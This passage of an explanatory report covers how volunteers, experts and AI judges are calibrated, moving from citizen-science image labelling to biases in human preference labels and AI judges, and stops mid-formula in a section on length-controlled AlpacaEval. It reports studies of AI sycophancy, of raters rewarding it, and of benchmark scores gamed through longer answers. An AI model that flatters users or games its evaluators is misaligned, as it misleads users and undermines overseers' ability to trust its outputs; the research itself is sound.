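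Recalibration worked here partly because the researchers had divided one set of cells at random between feedback and ordinary work. A company that used only clear-cut cells for feedback could learn the wrong correction. The formula also uses only the crowd's average, so it makes the same correction to every cell with the same average. It can correct a general reluctance to say "cancerous", but not a tendency to overlook one unusual kind of cancerous cell.

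Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items: one with a realistic share of positives, to measure performance, and one with more positives, to counteract the prevalence effect. Space Warps used a high share to teach new volunteers quickly what lenses look like, putting a simulated lens in one in five of their pictures. Marshall and colleagues worried that this would make volunteers over-optimistic, so they displayed the rate on the screen as a reminder that real lenses were much rarer. The blood-cell results suggest that some over-optimism may be useful in a first search, when a later stage can remove false alarms but nobody will recheck what the first stage missed.

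### Checking volunteers against experts

Scientists can use an expert sample, a small set of real items that specialists have labelled, instead of making items with known answers. The Euclid team did this in its audits. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) used an expert sample to check Snapshot Serengeti, a project where more than 28,000 volunteers identified animals in 1.51 million pictures from automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 27 people saw each picture, and the project used the most common answer.

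The volunteers' combined answers matched the experts' on 97.9% of 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. Individual experts matched the final expert verdict 96.6% of the time, so the crowd did better than a typical specialist working alone. The method probably overstated the crowd's accuracy a little, because two of the researchers made the final decision only when an expert had disagreed with the crowd or found a picture difficult. Nobody rechecked a picture if the crowd and the expert had both confidently made the same mistake.

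The overall figure also hides large differences between species. The crowd was right every time it reported a giraffe or a hippopotamus, but only 70% of the time for jackals and 50% for aardwolves (small relatives of the hyena). Volunteers missed rare species more often and also reported them more often when they were not there. False reports are a particular problem for rare animals because there are so many pictures of common ones to misidentify. If the cameras take 10,000 pictures of common animals and 20 of striped hyenas, and the crowd mistakes just 0.2% of the common animals for hyenas, half of the reported hyenas will be wrong even if the crowd recognises every real one.

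More votes helped with some species but not others. Overall accuracy rose from about 90% with five volunteers to 95% with ten, then levelled off near 98% after 20. For jackals, aardwolves and topi (a kind of antelope), accuracy improved little after about ten volunteers. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, it was still low after 30, as you would expect if people were making the same mistake.

Disagreement was still a good warning sign in this project. When volunteers mostly agreed, their answer was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 85% when their votes were more scattered. Galaxy Zoo could not rely on this, because blur can make nearly everyone agree on the wrong answer. A photograph of an antelope usually contains enough detail for someone to identify it, so people who know the species will disagree with those who don't. But the experts could not identify the animal in 29 of the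 pictures. The website had no button for "impossible to tell", so these pictures accounted for over a third of the crowd's recorded errors.

Accuracy in one project is a poor guide to accuracy in another. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compared three camera projects that used a similar method and found that volunteers on AmazonCam Tambopata were right 93.5% of the time, an error rate about three times that in the Serengeti.

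*A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) tests a remedy for SWAP's weakness with faint objects. In the Supernova Hunters project, volunteers compared new telescope images with older ones and decided whether each apparent new point of light was real or a fault in the image. Experts on the team, usually one of two people, had labelled the same objects. Volunteers were very good at judging bright objects but much less reliable on faint ones, so Wright and colleagues gave each volunteer a separate confusion matrix for each range of brightness.

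The table shows what share of the real objects each method missed when the researchers allowed a given share of the false ones through:

| False objects let through | Simple vote fraction | SWAP | SWAP with brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

SWAP clearly improved on counting votes equally, but allowing for brightness reduced misses by only another one or two percentage points. One likely reason is that each volunteer had seen only a few known-answer items in each brightness range, which made the separate matrices noisy. Another is that the project usually stopped after about seven votes. The correct matrix prevents votes against a faint object from counting too heavily, but seven uncertain votes still contain little information.

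SWAP did worse than simple vote fractions when the aim was to find nearly all the real objects. Finding 95% of them would have meant accepting 75% of the false ones with vote fractions and all of the false ones with SWAP, whether or not it used separate matrices for brightness. SWAP had apparently ranked some real objects at the very bottom, as in the example of the faint lens. This is acceptable if a project mainly needs a clean list of discoveries, but not if it needs to know how many objects exist.

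### Who checks the experts?

Wright and colleagues acknowledged that their results depended on every expert label being correct. Experts make mistakes, and they often disagree. In Snapshot Serengeti, experts gave the same count of animals in only 74% of the 135 pictures that more than one of them had examined. *Strong lensing in UNIONS* (2021), a search for gravitational lenses, found low agreement between graders despite written guidelines. The graders agreed most on the most striking lenses, where expert judgment is least needed.

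Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) tested lens experts in *The impact of human expert visual inspection*. They showed 47 researchers and eight citizen scientists 1,489 images, including simulated lenses, real lenses and objects known not to be lenses. When people saw the same image twice, they gave it the same grade on a four-point scale only 73% of the time. Some found nearly twice as many of the difficult lenses as others. Experience, academic rank and confidence did not predict who would do well, which is a problem for any project that treats a senior scientist's opinion as the truth.

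Using more experts reduces some of this error. Teams of six typically came within 0.1 of the whole group's average score for doubtful objects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and teams of 15 came within 0.05. But these figures measure how closely a team matches the whole group's opinion, which can itself be wrong. The test included 11 lenses that astronomers had confirmed by other means, most of them with very small rings or arcs, and the group scored them as non-lenses. Adding more experts would not have helped, and weighting people by skill made no difference to the study's results. A neural network gave some of the 11 high scores, which suggests that the images contained clues the experts could not see or did not use.

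Expert graders can take the same tests as volunteers. For an early Euclid search, *Euclid* (2024) split 41 experts into two independent teams and added six simulated lenses to the images as a check. Six lenses can show whether a team is paying attention, but are too few to measure how well each expert recognises each kind of lens.

The 2026 Euclid search calibrated its experts against one another. They graded each object A (a definite lens), B (probable), C (possible) or X (not a lens). To measure how generous a grader was, Holloway and colleagues:

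1. converted all grades to numbers, with A as 3, B as 2, C as 1 and X as 0;
2. averaged the other graders' scores for each object, and turned the average back into a grade;
3. counted how often the grader in question gave each grade to objects in each of these classes, which produced a four-by-four confusion matrix;
4. combined everyone's grades with Bayes' theorem, starting with equal probabilities for the four classes.

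Leaving the grader out of the average matters because people would otherwise be partly compared with themselves. To see how the correction works, suppose a generous grader gives an A to 90% of the objects that others consider definite lenses, 60% of the probable ones and 20% of the possible ones. An A from this person means a 53% chance that the object belongs in the definite class. A strict grader might give an A to 60% of the definite lenses, 5% of the probable ones and none of the possible ones, so an A from that person means a 92% chance.

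This removes individual optimism but not optimism that all the graders share. Suppose that grader k's score for object i is the true value t<sub>i</sub>, plus a bias b common to everyone, plus a personal leaning o<sub>k</sub> and some random error. Ignoring the random error, the difference between this score and the other graders' average is

$$(t_i + b + o_k) - (t_i + b + \bar{o}) = o_k - \bar{o}$$

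where ō is the average leaning of the others. The shared bias b cancels out, so the comparison cannot detect it. If every expert mistakes a certain kind of spiral arm for a lensed arc, they will all grade it A and each will appear perfectly calibrated. The volunteers may then learn the same mistake. In the second stage of the Euclid search, their feedback came from experts' grades, and one message told them that researchers had mostly agreed an image was a probable lens.

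Computer models of the lenses provide a partial check by testing whether a plausible arrangement of mass could bend the background galaxy's light into the shapes in the image. Lines and colleagues report that experts judged the model successful for 67% of grade A objects and 43% of grade B objects. Modelling is a more demanding test than looking at the image, but experts still made the final judgement.

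Holloway and colleagues propose calibrating graders against spectroscopy instead. Spectroscopy splits an object's light into its component colours to measure its redshift, which shows whether the arc lies far behind the supposed lens. A planned survey with the 4MOST instrument should provide enough confirmed and rejected candidates to convert experts' grades into probabilities.

*DESI Strong Lens Foundry II* (2025) illustrates why this is necessary. It compares three candidates that look much alike in ground-based images, each with a faint blue arc beside a red galaxy. Spectra confirmed one as a lens and ruled out the other two, but graders had given a B to both the real lens and one of the non-lenses. Three objects are too few to show how often this happens, and the record for the best candidates is fairly good. Rojas and colleagues cite a follow-up of 79 candidates in which spectra confirmed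 53 and ruled out only four, with the rest undecided.

If astronomers take spectra only of objects that experts have already selected as lenses, they can learn how many of those are false, but not how many real lenses the experts rejected. For that, they need spectra of galaxies chosen without regard to whether they look like lenses. Astronomers used such spectra to find the 11 small lenses that the experts in Rojas and colleagues' test later failed to recognise.

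## Systematic errors found in human feedback on AI

A spectrum can show that a supposed gravitational lens is an ordinary galaxy. Few judgements about AI outputs can be checked as decisively, and some have no correct answer, so researchers looking for shared errors in human feedback first have to decide what counts as an error.

### Errors and differences of opinion

A preference label often mixes matters of fact, such as whether a program runs or a claim is true, with matters of taste or value. If a rater (a person who judges AI outputs) prefers a friendly answer with a wrong date to a dry, accurate one, they may have missed the mistake or may care more about friendliness, and the label is the same either way. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists what human feedback actually measures as one of the field's urgent questions.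 It adds that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of biased judgement to open-ended writing.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. For rater i judging item j on occasion t, their model is

$$\text{label}_{ijt} = \text{truth}_j + \text{difficulty}_j + \text{tendency}_i + \text{moment}_{ijt}$$

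The last two terms are a rater's lasting habits and momentary lapses, which tend to average out over many different raters. The difficulty term belongs to the item, so adding raters doesn't remove it, just as it doesn't remove the shared bias b in the formula for averages. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the truth differ from rater to rater, so two people can disagree and both be right. They also offer a test of which version fits a given set of labels better.

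Researchers disagree about how often the second version applies. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, treat biased choices as errors to correct. They assume that people have true preferences, which cognitive biases can obscure. Their method asks an AI model to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects such a bias, then gives suspect choices less weight when training the reward model. It does this by multiplying the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by

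$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is about 0.95 when D is 0.2 and about 0.05 when D is 0.8. If A leads by two points in score, the predicted share of people choosing A is 87% when D is 0.2 but only 52% when D is 0.8, so the suspect choice, with the higher D, has little influence on the scores. The method made models less likely to prefer biased answers. However, the researchers simulated the biased labels, typically marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. Their results therefore show that the method can reduce a bias that an AI model can recognise, but they do not measure how biased real raters are.

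In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) reserve the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction. They argue that other disagreement reflects real differences in values, which datasets should preserve for their own sake. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, with fewer than a quarter of those disagreements due purely to error. They want developers to publish each rater's choices instead of a single combined label.

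Some papers take positions between treating label variation as noise and treating it as signal. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as either signal or noise in advance.

None of these approaches to disagreement reveals a shared bias. Publishing every label preserves a lone dissenting vote but does not show whether it is right, and comparing groups does not detect a mistake that every group makes.

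Researchers also need to know why a rater went wrong. Some raters miss a flaw, and better tools or more time might fix these perceptual errors. Others notice the flaw but discount it, and these motivational errors may need different instructions, or may not be errors at all.

### Confident wording

Tone can sway a rater, as can other surface features such as length, formatting and the order of the answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss false statements. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowd workers marked each answer for specific kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves and used their own judgments as a stand-in for the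 truth.

The table shows how often each group reported a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three tones by accuracy in the reverse of the correct order, so anyone using its labels to choose the most accurate tone would have picked the least accurate. The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

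The researchers' figures are rough. They split their sample among five sets of instructions (the other two varied the complexity of the language), leaving about 60 answers for each, which is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they say their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, neither problem seems large enough to explain why the crowd reported so few errors in the assertive answers.

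This looks like a perceptual error, because the instructions told the crowd workers to look for false statements and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they had no obvious reason to ignore a false statement they had found. Some may not have bothered to check, since the pay was only £0.60 for each pair of answers, and a confident tone may have made checking seem unnecessary.

A separate group of raters scored the answers' overall quality, and the reasons for their scores are less clear. In a first experiment on 900 answers, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. The raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them but given them little weight. In the later experiment, quality scores correlated strongly with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but good answers may naturally sound more assertive.

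Asking about each kind of error separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different question. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither factuality nor self-contradiction depends on the question. The workers' poor general impression of these answers had apparently affected their judgement of specific faults.

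AISI asks in its research agenda whether non-experts could use surface features, such as tone and confidence, to judge when to trust an AI system, as they do with human experts. The results for these 2023 models suggest that tone would be a poor guide unless developers first make sure a model sounds confident only when it is likely to be right.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when what it says is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in human preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the workers'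 choices.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The analysis had no proxy for whether the user's beliefs were true, so it could not distinguish a rater who rewarded flattery from one who rewarded agreement with a user who was right.

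In another experiment in the same paper, the correct answers were known. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one of them. Crowd workers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. The researchers selected each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts because a reward model scored it highly, so it resembled what a system trained to please raters might write. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

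These mistakes were probably perceptual. The crowd workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason to want agreement, and they could not look anything up. The test measures how well people recognise a persuasive falsehood rather than whether they like being agreed with.

A team at Meta has since made a much larger comparison. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade answers in three preference datasets on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. They compared the answer that raters preferred with the one they passed over:

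| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference for agreeable answers is real but modest in the first two datasets, and part of it is not bias. When users made a correct factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, as it should be if raters prefer answers that confirm true statements.

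When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable answers by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less agreeable ones by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This bias depends on who the raters are and what they are doing, whereas the blur in a distant galaxy's image affects everyone who looks at it. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the site, HH-RLHF paid crowd workers to judge as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

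Chatbot Arena's large gap could arise because voters may be judging answers to their own questions and may enjoy hearing that they are right. It could also arise because people are less likely to notice that a claim is false if they already believe it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the same raters which answer they prefer and, in a separate question, whether each answer is true. A rater who marks an answer as false but still prefers it has noticed the flaw and discounted it.

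Other experiments on sycophancy have had mixed results. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose sycophantic answers only about half the time, which suggests no overall preference for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If people do not recognise flattery as a bias, asking them to avoid it may not help much.

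The Meta study used an AI model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, which is a weaker test of truth than a list of known misconceptions. Its judgments matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples, and two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction. But AI graders may share a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, AI evaluators chose the sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did.

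### Checking an answer after seeing it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It matters for human feedback because raters usually see the AI's answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies using questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) whose correct answers the researchers already knew. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four.

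In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, talked to an AI model about them and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to about 70%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The odds that participants gave the AI's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong, which means they could partly tell good answers from bad ones but were, on average, persuaded by both.

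Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both choices before the conversation. They moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The analysis of those questions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read a detailed answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong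 ones. This also happened in a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Motivation is less likely to explain the errors, because the bonus gave people good reason to reject answers they recognised as wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong. If so, people would have seen the relevant evidence but misread what it meant for the answer.

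Alternatively, some of the questions may have been misleading and would have led people to the same wrong conclusion without the AI. The researchers recruited ten people who used only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than anyone in the main study. Ten people are too few to show how much harm seeing the AI's answer did, but the result suggests that seeing it did not help much.

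### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Developers often save time by having an AI suggest labels for people to correct. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 people do this. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and accepted or rejected a figure supposedly extracted from each by an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and they treated expert labels as correct. They scored each person on seven of the tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones.

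People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules for what should count as an emission, although those rules were at the bottom of every page.

More votes would increase this contrast. If seven people checked each figure independently, and each had the same chance of catching the error, a majority would reject about 98% of the mistyped numbers but only 14% of the figures that broke the rules. Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues note that, for this reason, agreement between reviewers can make labels look better than they are.

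People miss a broken rule mainly because they fail to understand what they see, but the experiment also showed signs of a motivational error. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, apparently to avoid the extra work. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

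Among the 1,230 participants who had completed an earlier survey, those who had expressed more favourable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate than the sceptics. A team of reviewers who are all enthusiastic about AI may therefore share a bias that a more mixed team would partly cancel out. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

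Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. People may also catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than they did here. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, but AISI expects people auditing AI systems to see outputs that are nearly all fine, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

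### The rater's condition

A rater's accuracy can change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined labels from 2,571 crowd workers who each classified 200 small photographs with known answers. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers selected such cases to simulate them, so these examples do not show how common the problem is.

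*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs of "autopilot" in three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in later batches, and agreement between the three fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. The texts had no known correct labels, so the study used agreement as a proxy for accuracy. The runs could also have grown longer because similar texts happened to appear together.

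Lapses of attention like these are perceptual. They become a shared bias only if many raters tire on the same items. Showing each rater the items in a different random order should turn much of the effect into random error, which averaging can reduce.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a motivational effect that would be harder to remove. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability becomes

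$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the probability without strain. If strain affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points to each, a 50% preference becomes 53%, however many labels the developer collects. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer an advantage of about 0.12 points.

Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the estimate of the bias less precise but does not change the bias itself.

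All these numbers are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented severe strain among content moderators, some of whom work for the same kinds of contractors as preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have shown that this strain changes preference labels, but they offer an audit framework with five testable predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional comfort will grow with their exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of each rater's work can check this. The idea would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and the models being rated.

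The audit can only compare a rater's choices with those made under other conditions, because there may be no correct amount of comfort to offer a distressed user. Even a clear drift would therefore not show which labels were wrong, and a developer would still have to decide which conditions produce the judgements it wants a reward model to learn.

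## Order swaps, controlled edits and length corrections in AI feedback

Researchers can measure some biases without deciding which answer is right. Swapping two AI answers on the screen changes neither of them, so a rater who preferred the left-hand answer should now prefer the right-hand one, just as someone who labels a spiral clockwise should label its mirror image anticlockwise. Researchers can also edit one property of an answer, such as its length, and see whether the rater's choice changes. If they have only existing votes, they can estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it, but this requires a much stronger assumption.

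### Swapping the order

Suppose that answer A deserves a score d points higher than answer B, and that raters add a bonus of b points to whichever answer comes first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

$$\text{A shown first: } d + b, \qquad \text{A shown second: } d - b$$

Half the sum of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b, as in the mirror test. If raters choose A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, the log-odds are about 3 and −1. That makes d about 1 and b about 2, so without the order effect raters would choose A about 73% of the time.

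Researchers often just average the two percentages, which here gives 61%. The better answer still comes out ahead, but the average understates its lead. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of AI models choosing between texts, also notes that showing every pair in both orders cancels the preference for a position but compresses the results towards 50%.

Order effects in human labels seem to be small, although few studies have tested them by swapping the answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers in reverse order and found that people were over 90% consistent on average. Some of the remaining inconsistency is probably random error. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

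Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time, well within the range expected by chance. They note that this result fits the balanced way the dataset was assembled, so it may be weaker evidence about voters than one would expect from such a large sample.

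A lopsided count is also hard to interpret unless the order of the answers is swapped. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Their separate helpfulness scores favoured the second answer by a similar margin, which fits both explanations. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports only a slight imbalance, but its cause is also undetermined.

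### Order effects in AI judges

Developers often ask an AI model to choose between answers because it costs less than paying people. These models' choices used to depend heavily on the order of the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, and that order affected GPT-4's choices most when the answers were close in quality.

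More recent judges show less order bias, but not all of them do. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. They counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers, then subtracted those that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. By this measure, the swap changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two older judges, and at most 6 for the newer ones. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. All eight had an order bias, of up to 24 verdicts per 100, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

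A judge can be very consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs to 21 AI judges in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Yet Qwen's reliability was 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same items repeatedly.

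A judge's order bias may also vary by task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on general questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on a dataset of summaries, reports 908 cases in which swapping the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a judge with little order bias on one task has little on another.

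### Cancelling the order effect

When a judge gives probabilities, a developer can average them over both orders, which requires running the judge twice. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. When a judge gives only a verdict, a common rule is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses this rule.

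A tie of this kind can mean that the judge is indifferent, but a strong order effect can also hide a real preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes GPT-4o choosing whichever option came first when offered $3,000 or a car. Treating such cases as 50–50 preferences made models' other choices easier to predict, which suggests that many such ties do reflect indifference. But in the example above, about 70% of comparisons would end as ties under this rule even though A has a one-point lead.

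Annotators usually see each pair of answers in only one order, so developers randomise which answer comes first. A typical reward model scores each answer separately and has no information about order, so randomisation turns the order effect into random error. This weakens the signal (61% instead of 73% in the example) but doesn't favour either answer. This protection fails if stronger models' answers appear second more often, because a preference for the second answer then becomes a preference for the way those models write.

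An evaluator that reads both answers together can learn a preference for a position even from randomly ordered data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowd workers' choices. The first tests always put the preferred reply in first place. When the researchers put it second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. If s(x, y) is the evaluator's score for reply x over reply y when x comes first, they could split each score into two parts:

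$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s(x,y) - s(y,x)\,], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s(x,y) + s(y,x)\,]$$

The part due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content. In the original test, the evaluator had been getting credit for choosing the first reply.

### Changing one thing at a time

Length and tone can't be swapped the way answer order can, so researchers change one property of an answer while trying to keep its content fixed, then check whether the verdict changes. Lukassen and colleagues tested all 15 of their AI judges this way, using padding, emotional rewrites and fake citations. Most of these edits came from an existing benchmark called CALM. They knew which answer was supposed to be better before the edit.

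It matters a great deal which answer the researchers edit. This is how often a typical typed decision model chose the better answer when one of the two had a fake citation:

| Where the citation was | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither answer | 66% |
| The worse answer | 81% |
| The better answer | 41% |

The judges distrusted the citation. This distrust looked like good judgement when the citation was attached to the worse answer, which is where CALM makes most of its edits. A benchmark that edits only one side can therefore fail to detect a bias or score it as accuracy.

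Padding had a similar effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, favoured padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalised them, even rejecting the better answer because it was padded. Subtracting points for length would therefore make sense for the older judge but make the newer ones worse. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in their 21 judges. However, they compared answers that naturally differed in length, and the longer ones may have contained useful detail as well as padding.

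It is hard to change only one property of an answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, which would remove that advantage. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would be expected if some had damaged more than the tone. Judges may also have had good reason to distrust the citations, which were invented and sometimes implausible.

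A control can rule out some of these explanations. CALM tests for prejudice by adding a note that an answer's author belongs to a particular group, such as refugees. Lukassen and colleagues added a note saying "software engineer" to other copies of the answers and found that it changed about as many verdicts as the group notes did, so the judges were reacting slightly to the presence of a note rather than to the group it named.

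Controlled edits with human raters are less common. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges deliberately flawed answers and found a bias in how they rated factual errors. Hosking and colleagues came close to a controlled edit when they compared assertive and cautious answers, but the model wrote a new answer for each tone, so the facts could change too. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that public voting sites randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the words the same. This would directly measure how much bold text and headings affect votes.

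### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

Without such experiments, developers estimate the effect of length from existing votes. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that developers could easily exploit the judge's preference for long answers. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

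Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the probability that the model wins is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

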